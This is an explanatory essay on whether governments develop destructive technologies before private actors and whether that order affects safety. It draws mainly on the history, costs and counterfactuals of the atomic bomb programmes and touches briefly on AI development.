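# Do governments develop destructive technologies before private actors, and does the order affect safety?

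## What does it mean to develop a destructive technology first?

A destructive technology is one that lets its holder kill people or cause damage on a large scale, whether or not that was its purpose. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Explosives, aircraft, poison gas, cultivated pathogens and software for breaking into computers also qualify, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may. Who develops such a technology first matters because, for a while, the first holder decides how carefully to handle it and how widely to share it.

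The US government funded and directed the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in 1945, whereas companies have built the most capable AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025, or 91.6 percent of the year's total, and one from academia. The research organisation Epoch AI selects these models by hand, so the list is incomplete and would presumably omit a secret government system. Still, the AI systems that people can buy came from firms.

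### Three claims

People discussing governments and dangerous technology tend to conflate three claims. The order claim is that states develop a destructive technology before private actors do. The acceleration claim is that state programmes make the technology exist sooner than it otherwise would. The safety claim is that a state lead makes the world safer.

Tomasik (2013) makes claims about order, acceleration and safety in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. On order, he thought it unlikely that the militaries of powerful countries would let AI research go on in private indefinitely, and he cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET (the US military's forerunner of the internet) as examples of what the American government can do when it tries. On acceleration, he worried that talk of an arms race might lead governments to start racing earlier and leave less time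 to prepare. On safety, he thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, among whom compromise might be impossible, but he also expected hostile governments to skimp on precautions in order to win. More than a decade later, companies still lead in AI, which does not refute his long-run forecast about order and has no bearing on his claims about acceleration and safety.

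The claims about order, acceleration and safety don't follow from one another. A government may develop a technology first without accelerating it much, if a company was a month behind and would have finished anyway. A government may also accelerate a technology and still come second, by paying for open research that a company then turns into a working device. Someone who accepts that a government both developed the atomic bomb first and accelerated it can still think this made the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the extra control outweighs the earlier arrival. Companies lead in AI, but the world might still be safer if a government did.

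Two measures of time also need separating. Lead time is the number of years between the first state and the first private actor to have a working device. Acceleration is the number of years by which a programme brings the technology forward. Write S for the year of the first state device, P for the year of the first private one, F for whichever of the two came first, and N for the year in which somebody would have had the device if the programme had never existed. Then

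lead time = P − S

acceleration = N − F

In a hypothetical case, a state builds a device in 1950 and no company builds one until 1980, but a rival state would otherwise have built it in 1952. The lead time is thirty years and the acceleration is two. In a second case, the state again builds the device in 1950 and a company copies it in 1951, but without the state programme nobody would have had it until 1970. The lead time is one year and the acceleration is twenty. A long lead time is therefore not evidence of a large acceleration.

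A successful state programme can also shorten the time it takes others, including private actors, to develop the same technology. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that one of the most important secrets about the bomb was that it was possible at all, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

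### Stages

Whether an actor was first also depends on which stage one counts. The stages are the idea, proof that the idea works, a working device, production at scale, and spread to other actors. Different actors can lead at each stage.

The idea for the atomic bomb came from a private individual, but governments were the first to build the device and the factories to produce it. The physicist Leo Szilard, working independently, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told few people. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms split, and published the finding. In April 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements indicating that the splitting released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. It is harder to say who first proved that a bomb was possible. The Paris measurements established the principle, but nobody knew whether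 a bomb was years or decades away until governments funded the research.

Ord's distinction between "insight" and "grind" helps to explain the handover. Some steps need insight, meaning sudden progress by very talented people, and others need grind, meaning steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. A lone physicist can supply insight, but grind favours whoever has the most money, which in wartime is usually a government, though nothing guarantees this. Copying takes less of both. Soviet scientists, for example, learned through espionage in 1943 that plutonium was valuable for a bomb, so they did not have to work it out themselves.

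### Telling state from private

A state programme is work that a government both pays for and directs. A private actor is a company, university group, armed group or individual that acts on its own account. A company that builds a plant under a government contract is therefore part of a state programme. A professor on a public salary is a private actor if he chooses his own research.

The developer of a technology has to be whoever directed the work, because counting employees can be misleading. At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people, and Ord notes that this figure covers only contractors and leaves out several thousand military personnel. The project would look largely private if judged by who employed the staff, but the government chose the goal, funded the work and set the timetable. Szilard's idea of the chain reaction is a hard case for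 the opposite reason, since a government held the patent application but had not directed the work. He transferred the application to the British Navy to keep it secret, but the idea still counts as private because the Navy had not set him the problem.

The test is harder to apply when the state and private actors are both involved. Tomasik predicted that governments would control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google", but those are different outcomes. A government is running a state programme if it takes over a laboratory and sets its aims, but is only a customer if it just buys the laboratory's products. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain governments oversee. Most military technology, according to the essay, relies on an open industrial base, with some secret knowledge in the last few steps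 of production. Such weapons can't be classed as wholly "state" or "private", so the test has to be applied to each stage of production.

The drawback is that, under this rule, much of what private engineers worked out counts as the state's work, so the rule can be used to identify who was in command but not who had the talent.

### Why the answers need counterfactuals

Dates can establish only who developed a technology first. A state built the first atomic bomb, but the claim that no company would have built it first if the state had not tried is a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened if one thing in the past had been different. Claims about whether a government accelerated a technology or made it safer are also counterfactual by definition. The absence of private rivals does not show that private actors were unable to build a weapon, since a government that has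 one may forbid others to make it.

Levy (2015) argues in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that any historical explanation that calls one thing a cause of another implies that the outcome would probably have been different without it. Statistics does little to avoid such counterfactuals here, because destructive technologies are few and differ in cost, purpose and period all at once. Fearon (1991) holds in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that analysts with few cases and many variables have to argue from counterfactuals. Even with large datasets, King and Zeng (2007) warn in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* that if the imagined case is too far from the data, the result comes from the model's assumptions rather than from evidence.

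Many historians distrust counterfactual reasoning. E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game, and Levy concedes that people build "counterfactuals of convenience" to support views they already hold. Lebow (2000) replies in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since ordinary narratives rest on unstated assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. He also reports an experiment in which he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when they considered the second. A historian might well respond differently if asked when a government bomb became inevitable than if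 asked how long a company could still have built one first.

The credibility of a counterfactual depends partly on how much of history it changes. Levy prefers a "minimal rewrite", a small alteration that is easy to imagine. For example, a British report on the bomb lay unread in an American official's files until Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had responded. It is easy to picture history without that flight, but hard to picture it without the Second World War, because whatever prevented the war would also have changed the science, the flow of refugees and the budgets.

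When we imagine a different history, the rest of that history must also fit the change. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and supposed that motor cars would have developed in their place. Jon Elster objected that the technology behind the motor car would have made railways possible too. It would be the same mistake to estimate when a company could have built an atomic bomb without state programmes by assuming that it could have bought enriched uranium, because state programmes created the market for it.

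Knowing what a project cost helps because it narrows the question from whether a firm could have done it to whether a firm could have paid for it. Comparing rivals who faced the same problem helps more. Ord calls the wartime race "something of a natural experiment", since the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all attempted the bomb, and we can see where each got stuck. But all five were governments at war, so the comparison is better evidence about which obstacles were difficult than about how a company would have met them. Their efforts were also not independent, since the Americans and British became partners and the Soviet Union spied on both.

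Arguments about what would have happened get weaker the further ahead they reach, because they depend on more steps. If a conclusion depends on five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, it is only about 33 percent likely. A claim about when the bomb would have arrived is therefore more reliable than one about how dangerous the following half century would have been. The safety claim is usually of the second kind, so it is the hardest of the three to judge.

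Finally, removing one event may change history little if a rival would soon have caused a similar one. A Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often named as a cause of US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would come along soon. Bomb programmes may be similar. Without one country's programme, another country may have finished the work a little later, but removing every country's programme would no longer be a small change to history. An estimate of how much governments accelerated the bomb is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which programmes it assumes were removed.

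### The physics of the nuclear case

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus can split. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The course of the reaction depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly one, it runs steadily, as in a power station. If k is above one, it grows geometrically, which is how splitting atoms can release enough energy to destroy a city. After n rounds there are kⁿ splits for every one at the start, so with k equal to two, 67 rounds multiply the number more than 10²⁰ times.

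Few materials can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes fissile materials, chiefly certain forms of uranium and plutonium, which can, from other radioactive substances such as cobalt and caesium, which cannot. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different number of neutrons) needed for a uranium weapon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but it is slow and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, and operators can reconfigure the plants that make this fuel to enrich much further. Enrichment is therefore dual-use, with both civilian and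 military purposes.

Plutonium, the other fissile material, barely exists in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium-238. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them more easily than they could separate isotopes. But the used fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Both routes require large, costly plants. These plants are the bottleneck, meaning a scarce, expensive and easily watched input without which nobody can make the weapon. In *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States and the Former Soviet Union*, Bunn and Holdren (1997) judge that the main technical barrier for additional states and smaller groups has been limited access to fissile material rather than lack of knowledge. They add that political barriers matter too, above all the norm behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a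 country without a bomb may have chosen not to build one. The Manhattan Project's spending reflects the importance of the material. In Ord's breakdown, about half of the budget went to the three enrichment plants and 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

Raw uranium is much harder to control. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain held about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, but low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to monopolize. Enrichment has also become easier. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built working centrifuges using engineering techniques that already existed. Ord estimates that centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods.

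## Who began work on the atomic bomb, and why did governments finish it?

Universities, research funds and a few private backers paid for the science behind the atomic bomb between 1933 and 1939. Governments took over between 1939 and 1942, as the problem changed from understanding uranium to building factories. Several companies were also interested in nuclear energy in these years, but none set out to build a bomb on its own.

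### Ideas in search of money

Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, so he did not know which material, if any, would sustain one. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, calls the patent speculative and rejects the popular description of it as a patent on the bomb. Szilard claimed only that a neutron chain reaction, if somebody could start one, would be useful for producing power and new radioactive elements. A working chain reaction would not have guaranteed a bomb, because an explosion has technical requirements that a reactor does not.

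Szilard looked for a commercial backer. In 1934 he wrote to Hugo Hirst, who ran Britain's General Electric Company, and enclosed pages from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic energy transforms industry. Nothing came of the approach. The War Office saw no reason to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty, which ran the navy, accepted it in 1936 at Szilard's request, and it stayed secret until 1949. As of 1936, neither department had paid to pursue the idea, and Wellerstein doesn't blame officials for doubting its importance, given how theoretical it was.

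The physicist Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome had more success with companies because they had a method to sell. In October 1934 Fermi found that neutrons produced far more radioactivity in many elements if they first passed through paraffin, which slowed them down. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes how the group patented the method and chose Gabriello Giannini, a businessman and former student of Fermi's, to sell it. Giannini discussed the patents with American companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse, and in 1935 he formed a partnership with the Dutch firm Philips, which wanted to make neutron tubes. The most likely product was radioactive material for medicine, and power was a more distant hope. Slow neutrons later proved essential to the reactors that made plutonium, so companies had a commercial interest in part of the bomb's technology several years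 before any government had a bomb programme.

### Fission and the Paris patents

Fermi's group had split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought it had made new, heavier elements, and nobody corrected the mistake for four years. Then Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a former member of their team who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the nucleus had split. Hahn published almost at once, despite his worries about the Nazi regime.

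After that, the chain reaction was easy to think of. According to Ord, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week, whereas only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had seen it in the previous six years. Szilard tried to persuade the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie refused. Sweet (2025) repeats the historian Spencer Weart's explanation that Joliot-Curie believed in open science and did not want rivals to overtake him, but also expected that his team would have trouble raising money for industrial nuclear energy if it failed to publish first.

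The Paris team filed three patents on 1, 2 and 3 May 1939. Wellerstein's *This Week in Nuclear History* describes the two reactor patents. One covered a reactor that would produce useful heat from uranium, using heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow the neutrons. The other covered ways to control the reaction, including rods that absorb neutrons and, less practically, vibrating the whole device. The team's patent on explosive charges covered the use of fission as an explosive, including in war, so the team had applied to patent an atomic bomb, at least in outline, six years before anyone built one.

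Joliot-Curie then travelled to Brussels to find an industrial partner. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga held the most important uranium mines, in the Belgian Congo. According to *French atomic reactor* in Europhysics News, the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding and drafted an agreement, and the company provided eight tons of uranium oxide. Union Minière had a commercial reason to help, because it had been mining the ore for its radium and a nuclear power industry would have created a market for the uranium.

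The team filed its patents on behalf of a state research fund, but the Paris project counts as private because no ministry had directed the work. That began to change within months, when war broke out in September 1939 and Joliot-Curie explained his aims to Raoul Dautry, the armaments minister. The team needed heavy water, which only one plant, in Norway, produced. Dautry sent an officer, Jacques Allier, on a secret mission to get it, and Allier brought 167 litres back to France in March 1940. A company could have bought heavy water in peacetime, but with Germany also seeking supplies, it took a government to secure the stock.

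The German invasion ended the project a few weeks later. Joliot-Curie stayed in France, while his collaborators Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski took the heavy water to England. The British physicist Patrick Blackett later judged that the team would almost certainly have built the world's first reactor if Germany had not invaded. Sweet is less sure, because the patents contain nothing like a diagram of a real reactor. He grants, though, that Joliot-Curie was exceptionally good at making equipment. In 1959 an American court rejected the reactor patents because they would not have taught a skilled person how to build a reactor. Wellerstein thinks the ruling was a little unfair, since the patents were written twenty years earlier, before reactors existed.

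Blackett's judgement is at least plausible, since the Paris team was generally one to three weeks ahead of Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University. But he was talking about a reactor. The French had the idea of a bomb but no practical way to obtain the material for one, because they had no means of enriching uranium and had not realised that a reactor would also turn uranium-238 into plutonium.

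### The first American money

American research also started privately. Early in 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, Benjamin Liebowitz, to rent radium for experiments at Columbia on the neutrons that fission releases. He soon turned to the government. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard led the early efforts to get government support because American-born nuclear physicists were so unused to the idea of military work.

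Szilard and Albert Einstein prepared a letter, dated August 1939, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a large mass of uranium might sustain a chain reaction, which could lead to a bomb. They sincerely feared a German bomb, though this fear later proved exaggerated. The economist Alexander Sachs presented the case to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, notes that the meeting started the American programme but did not move the president to immediate action.

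For the next three years the United States spent only about $15 million on the problem. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. American researchers spent two years considering only bombs that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat of the reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. The Americans learned from the British that a bomb needs fast neutrons.

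### The British report

Frisch had by then moved to the University of Birmingham, where he worked with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need about a kilogram of uranium-235. Physicists had assumed it would need tons. Their figure was too low, but it made a bomb seem possible. As enemy aliens they had little access to politicians, so they gave their memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department. He passed it to Henry Tizard, who chaired a government committee on air defence, and it reached the physicist G. P. Thomson. Tizard told the War Cabinet that the subject was very unlikely to yield anything of military significance.

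Thomson nevertheless led an investigation by a government committee code-named MAUD. British universities paid for the research at first. The government began funding it only in September 1940, with contracts of a few thousand pounds each, and even then several of the professors remained on university salaries.

The MAUD Committee finished its work in July 1941 with its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb*. Its members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they now concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million, and they recommended giving the work the highest priority. They also argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would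 want to be without such a weapon unless every country disarmed. That argument gave a government reason to pay for the bomb, but it would not have persuaded a company's shareholders.

Historians dispute how much Britain contributed to the finished bomb. Lee contrasts the British claim to have invented the bomb with the Manhattan Project's official history, which put the British technical and engineering contribution at "practically nil". Both sides may be partly right, because Britain built none of the large plants but its scientists changed American opinion about whether they were worth building.

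### What ICI wanted

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, was involved in the bomb project from early on. It sent a representative to MAUD meetings and took a £5,000 government order for uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. After consulting an engineer at the manufacturer Metropolitan-Vickers, ICI estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

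ICI's own aim was to produce power, and it proposed to take charge of developing nuclear power as an industrial venture. This was a more serious offer than Szilard had ever received, because ICI had its own chemists, engineers and plants. The Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee*, a catalogue entry for papers on ICI's negotiations, records that Halban worked with the company in 1941 on using nuclear energy, and that a committee coordinated ICI's research with the universities'.

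The British government kept control instead, because politicians considered nuclear research and materials too sensitive to leave to private industry. Nuclear power was also hard to separate from weapons, since both needed the same uranium and many of the same scientists, and the MAUD scientists had advised that power was not worth pursuing during the war. After their report, the government formed a directorate with the cover name Tube Alloys. According to *The British Mission*, it was part of the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, with Wallace Akers of ICI as technical head and a senior minister, Sir John Anderson, in charge of policy.

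ICI stayed involved in the work. Tube Alloys paid universities and businesses for nuclear research, and NDA Archives' *1940s*, a history of the British nuclear industry, singles out ICI among the businesses. But the company was now working for a state programme, which a former ICI manager ran for the government. ICI's proposal is good evidence that a large company would have paid for some nuclear research, but weak evidence that one would have paid for a bomb. Because the government refused the proposal, nobody found out how much ICI was willing to spend.

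### The full commitment of 1942

The British findings had their greatest effect in Washington. According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for Roosevelt, received a draft of the findings in July 1941, days after a disappointing report from American scientists. The draft gave him a definite plan from physicists he and the president respected. Bush strengthened the uranium committee and asked for a new American review, partly to check the British results. The reviewers reached similar conclusions in November, although they were less optimistic about the bomb's power and how long it would take to build.

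Oliphant's visit helped bring the British results to American scientists, and he and the physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. Ord dates full American commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received a high priority for scarce materials. That was almost nine years after Szilard's idea and more than three years after the Paris patents. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the project in the next three years as it had in the previous three.

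Nobody could have known in 1939 that the work would justify such spending, so governments paid for small studies first and committed more when the results were encouraging. A company might have done the same up to this point, but few companies could have taken the next step, as the American government did.

### What the programme cost

Ord puts the cost of the American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 percent of GDP. The workforce peaked at some 125,000, or about one in every 500 American workers. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

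Most of the money went into industrial plants. The uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, received 60 percent, and the plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, received 20 percent. Roughly two thirds of all spending went on construction and one third on operation. Theoretical and practical scientific work accounted for only about 8 percent. That share understates the scientists' importance, because salaries were low compared with the price of a factory and money could not quickly produce more first-rate physicists. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part.

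The bomb programme's cost was modest for a government at war but enormous for a company. It equalled nine days of American war spending, and the United States spent nearly three times as much on clothing for the war. General Motors, then the largest American manufacturer, earned about $200 million after tax in 1941. In 1943 it announced plans to invest $500 million over several years after the war, which implies low hundreds of millions a year at most. The bomb programme spent nearly twice that $500 million in 1944 alone.

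Cost alone does not fully explain why governments, rather than companies, finished the bomb. A group of the largest companies could perhaps have raised $1.83 billion, and a builder with hindsight would have needed much less. Hanford and the Los Alamos laboratory together cost about $440 million, based on Ord's percentages. That figure excludes some research and smaller plants, but it suggests that a company the size of General Motors might have been able to afford a programme limited to plutonium. No company had that hindsight in 1942, and a company would still have needed a reason to build a bomb.

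### Why no company would have paid

A company that built a bomb could have sold it lawfully only to a government, and in practice only to its own government or an ally. A government that is the only buyer can set the price, forbid other sales or take over the work. Governments did take over the work on the bomb. When Szilard tried to use his patent rights in the first reactors to gain more say over how the Manhattan Project was run, Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed them over.

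The lawful civilian use of fission was to generate power, and its commercial prospects were uncertain even after the bomb had shown that fission worked. In a House of Commons debate in March 1946, one MP said that a serious start on atomic power would need at least £30 million (Hansard 1946). John Wilmot, the minister of supply, replied that uranium would replace only a power station's fuel, which MPs put at 28 percent of the cost of producing electricity. Even free uranium would therefore have cut that cost by little more than a quarter, before counting the extra cost of the reactor. Wilmot expected nuclear power to compete with coal eventually but would not say when. With these prospects, an investor might have paid for research, as ICI and Union Minière were prepared to, but probably not for the largest industrial project yet attempted.

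Nor did anyone know whether a bomb would work. An inventor can usually build a small, cheap model of a new engine, but a bomb below the critical mass does not explode at all. The MAUD Committee called this an outstanding difficulty of the scheme, since even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. Ord compares the position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder loses its money whether or not it wins. If C is the cost of the attempt, p the chance of success and V the value of the prize, the attempt is worthwhile only when

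p × V > C

If a company had put the chance of success at one half and had known in advance that the cost would be $1.83 billion, it would have needed a prize worth more than $3.66 billion to expect a profit. That is about 18 years of General Motors' profits at the 1941 rate. A government could count victory, or protection against an enemy's bomb, as part of the prize's value, while a company could count only what someone would pay it.

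Nobody knew how much the work would cost. The British estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine barriers, would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American plant that used this method cost nearly $480 million, 26 percent of the programme's budget. The plants differed in design and output, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a company that had budgeted on the British estimate would have run out of money long before it finished.

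The United States dealt with uncertainty by paying for several methods at once. The British had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge. A company with limited funds would have had good reason to follow this advice, since it came from the best-informed group in the world. The Americans tried all five methods. They abandoned the centrifuge, but they linked the other three enrichment methods in series to produce uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and they used plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The two bombs were ready within three days of each other, although the uranium process cost about three times as much. Paying for both was wasteful in hindsight, but in 1942 it protected the project in case one of them failed.

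Finally, a company could not have counted on buying everything it needed in wartime. The United States and Britain rationed metals, machinery and skilled labour, and a private project would have had to compete for them with orders for aircraft and ships. Groves's project had official priority. When copper ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets of the electromagnetic plant, a loan no company could have expected for its own venture.

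Of these obstacles, the shortage of materials would have ended with the war, and experience would have reduced the uncertainty about cost, but there would still have been no lawful market for a bomb. Companies were willing to pay for nuclear research when they expected it to lead to a civilian product, so the lack of a market is probably the best explanation of why they stopped short of a bomb.

### What the contractors did

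Private companies still did most of the building. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the Hanford plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had accused it of profiteering from munitions during the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid another such accusation. Union Carbide, another chemical company, ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera maker Kodak, ran the electromagnetic plant.

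The contractors also solved technical problems. DuPont's engineers gave the Hanford reactors about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, as a safety margin. In September 1944 the first reactor shut down within a day of starting because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. The operators overcame the effect by loading uranium into the spare channels. Without those channels, they would have had to rebuild the reactor or run it at low power.

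The companies, however, did not own what they produced. Turchetti reports that DuPont, General Electric, Westinghouse, Standard Oil and Kellogg all agreed to let the government decide who would hold the rights to inventions made under its contracts, though some contracts allowed a company to use an invention outside the atomic programme. The project's patent office had recorded more than 5,600 inventions by January 1947, and Wellerstein describes the office's purpose as complete government ownership of the field. The scientists also gave up their rights. Fermi signed over his Los Alamos inventions to the government for a symbolic dollar, and Turchetti argues that many inventors accepted the arrangement because they preferred military control to losing their work to private companies.

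The government had more trouble acquiring the rights to earlier private work. Glenn Seaborg's team at the University of California had done much of the basic chemistry of plutonium before it had a government contract, so it was unclear who owned the patents. The inventors, the university and the government all wanted them, and the dispute lasted until 1955, when the government paid the inventors $100,000 each. In 1953, Fermi and his Italian colleagues received $300,000 for the slow-neutron patent. These payments suggest that much of the programme's science had begun outside government control.

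DuPont and Union Carbide had the engineering ability to build the plants, but the government bore the risk of failure and was the only customer. The two companies' success therefore doesn't show that private companies would have started the work themselves.

### The five wartime programmes

Government support was not enough on its own either, since only one of the five programmes, the American one, produced a bomb during the war. The table below draws mainly on Ord's comparison.

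| Programme | Government support | Where it stalled | Position in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small from October 1939, full from September 1942 | Three years under a weak committee; two years considering only slow neutrons | Had tested one bomb and dropped two |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Wrong measurement of graphite; too little labour and industrial capacity | Had merged its work with the American programme |
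| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Wrong measurement of graphite; too little heavy water; inefficient reactor design | Defeated, after coming close to a working reactor |
| Soviet Union | Official from 1939, reduced in 1941, moderate from 1943 | German invasion; shortage of uranium; inefficient reactor design | Expanding, but without a working reactor |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Shortage of uranium | Defeated, without a reactor |

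Several of the delays came from mistakes that were easy to make and would have been easy to correct. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Graphite works well if it is pure enough, but British and German scientists measured it wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. The Americans later told the British about the error. The Germans never found it, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

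The arrangement of the uranium mattered as much. In July 1939 Szilard concluded that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator would work best. The Germans used layers for most of their experiments and tried a lattice only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them. Soviet scientists considered only a uniform mixture, which needs enriched uranium, so they thought they couldn't build a reactor until they learned otherwise through espionage in 1943.

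A company working alone and in secret could have made the same kind of error. The Americans and British caught some of each other's mistakes because they exchanged results. The British corrected the Americans on fast neutrons, and the Americans corrected the British on graphite. A private team could have avoided these mistakes by luck or talent, as Szilard did with the lattice, but it would have had fewer people to check its work, and commercial secrecy would have discouraged it from asking rivals for help.

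The Soviet Union and Japan had more basic difficulties. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. It had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Japan quickly assembled about 100 researchers but was also short of uranium. Neither government could spare much while it was fighting for survival or running out of supplies, so their failures are weak evidence about what a well-funded company could have done in peacetime.

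Britain is the closest comparison to a company with good scientists and a limited budget. In the summer of 1941, British theoretical work was ahead of American work, and Britain had a costed plan and could call on ICI's engineers. British officials considered building a bomb without American help, but they found the projected cost staggering and concluded that the project would disrupt other war work and probably produce a bomb too late to affect the war in Europe. In August 1943 Britain agreed to merge its programme with the American one.

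## When would the bomb have come without the wartime government programmes?

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, about six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin. Estimates of when it would otherwise have come range from about a decade later to never. They differ partly because people are asking different questions. Some imagine the war without the American crash programme, some imagine no war either, and some are asking about nuclear power rather than bombs.

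### Nuclear power without the military

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Ruttan (2006) examined six technologies that American military spending helped to develop. He thought nuclear power was the clearest case, and wrote that without military procurement it "would not have been developed at all". His evidence is mostly about who paid. Private companies had developed ordinary electric power on their own, but Fermi's team built the first reactor for the bomb programme. In 1950 the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine. That choice led directly to the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over American nuclear technology after the war, built the station with a local electricity company. By the mid-1960s water-cooled reactors were standard in the industry. The electricity companies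 had done little nuclear research because they assumed a reactor was just another way to boil water.

Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, rejects Ruttan's claim about nuclear power. He doubts that it is a general-purpose technology, since in 2004 it supplied only 20 percent of American electricity and 8 percent of American energy. His main objection to the other five cases is that Ruttan traced how each technology developed without seriously asking how else it might have developed. Researchers do not stop working because the armed forces decline to fund them, and a large military buyer can draw them away from designs that would have suited civilians better.

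The same reasoning applies to the submarine reactor. A submarine needs compact power that lets it stay underwater for a long time, almost regardless of cost, whereas a power station needs to produce cheap electricity. The Navy's role is good evidence that the military decided which reactor the nuclear power industry used, but it gives little evidence that the industry would not have existed without the Navy.

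Events before 1942 also suggest that nuclear power would eventually have come without the military. The Paris team, Union Minière and ICI had all taken an interest in it before any government had committed to building a bomb. But none of them knew what a reactor would cost, and the economics stayed poor for a long time. RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*, written when the first very large American reactors were on order, predicted that they would compete with fossil fuels in much of the country in the early 1970s, about thirty years after the first reactor. The armed forces had paid for much of the development in between. Official forecasts of nuclear generation were low in 1954, high in 1957 and low again in 1962, and a private investor would have had to keep its own money invested through those changes. It is therefore reasonable to think that nuclear power would have come much later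 without the military.

In *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, Yglesias imagines that the war never happened, because the German government of 1930 spent its way out of the Depression and Hitler never took power. Physicists would then have had no reason to flee Europe, and nobody would have decided that a government should heavily fund work on the fission experiments of 1938 and 1939. Scientists would have built a few research reactors over several years, and engineers would then have asked whether reactors could produce electricity at a reasonable price. Weapons would have followed as an offshoot of civilian work, much as tanks followed the internal combustion engine. Yglesias thinks commercial nuclear power would have come later but spread further, because regulators would have treated it as one source of electricity among others.

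On this view, the Manhattan Project sped up nuclear science but delayed commercial nuclear power, so anyone estimating how much it accelerated development has to specify what was being developed. Britain's Calder Hall, which Yglesias calls the first nuclear power station, opened in 1956 mainly to make plutonium for bombs, with electricity as a side benefit. A programme like that could easily give a country early reactors but leave it with a badly designed power industry.

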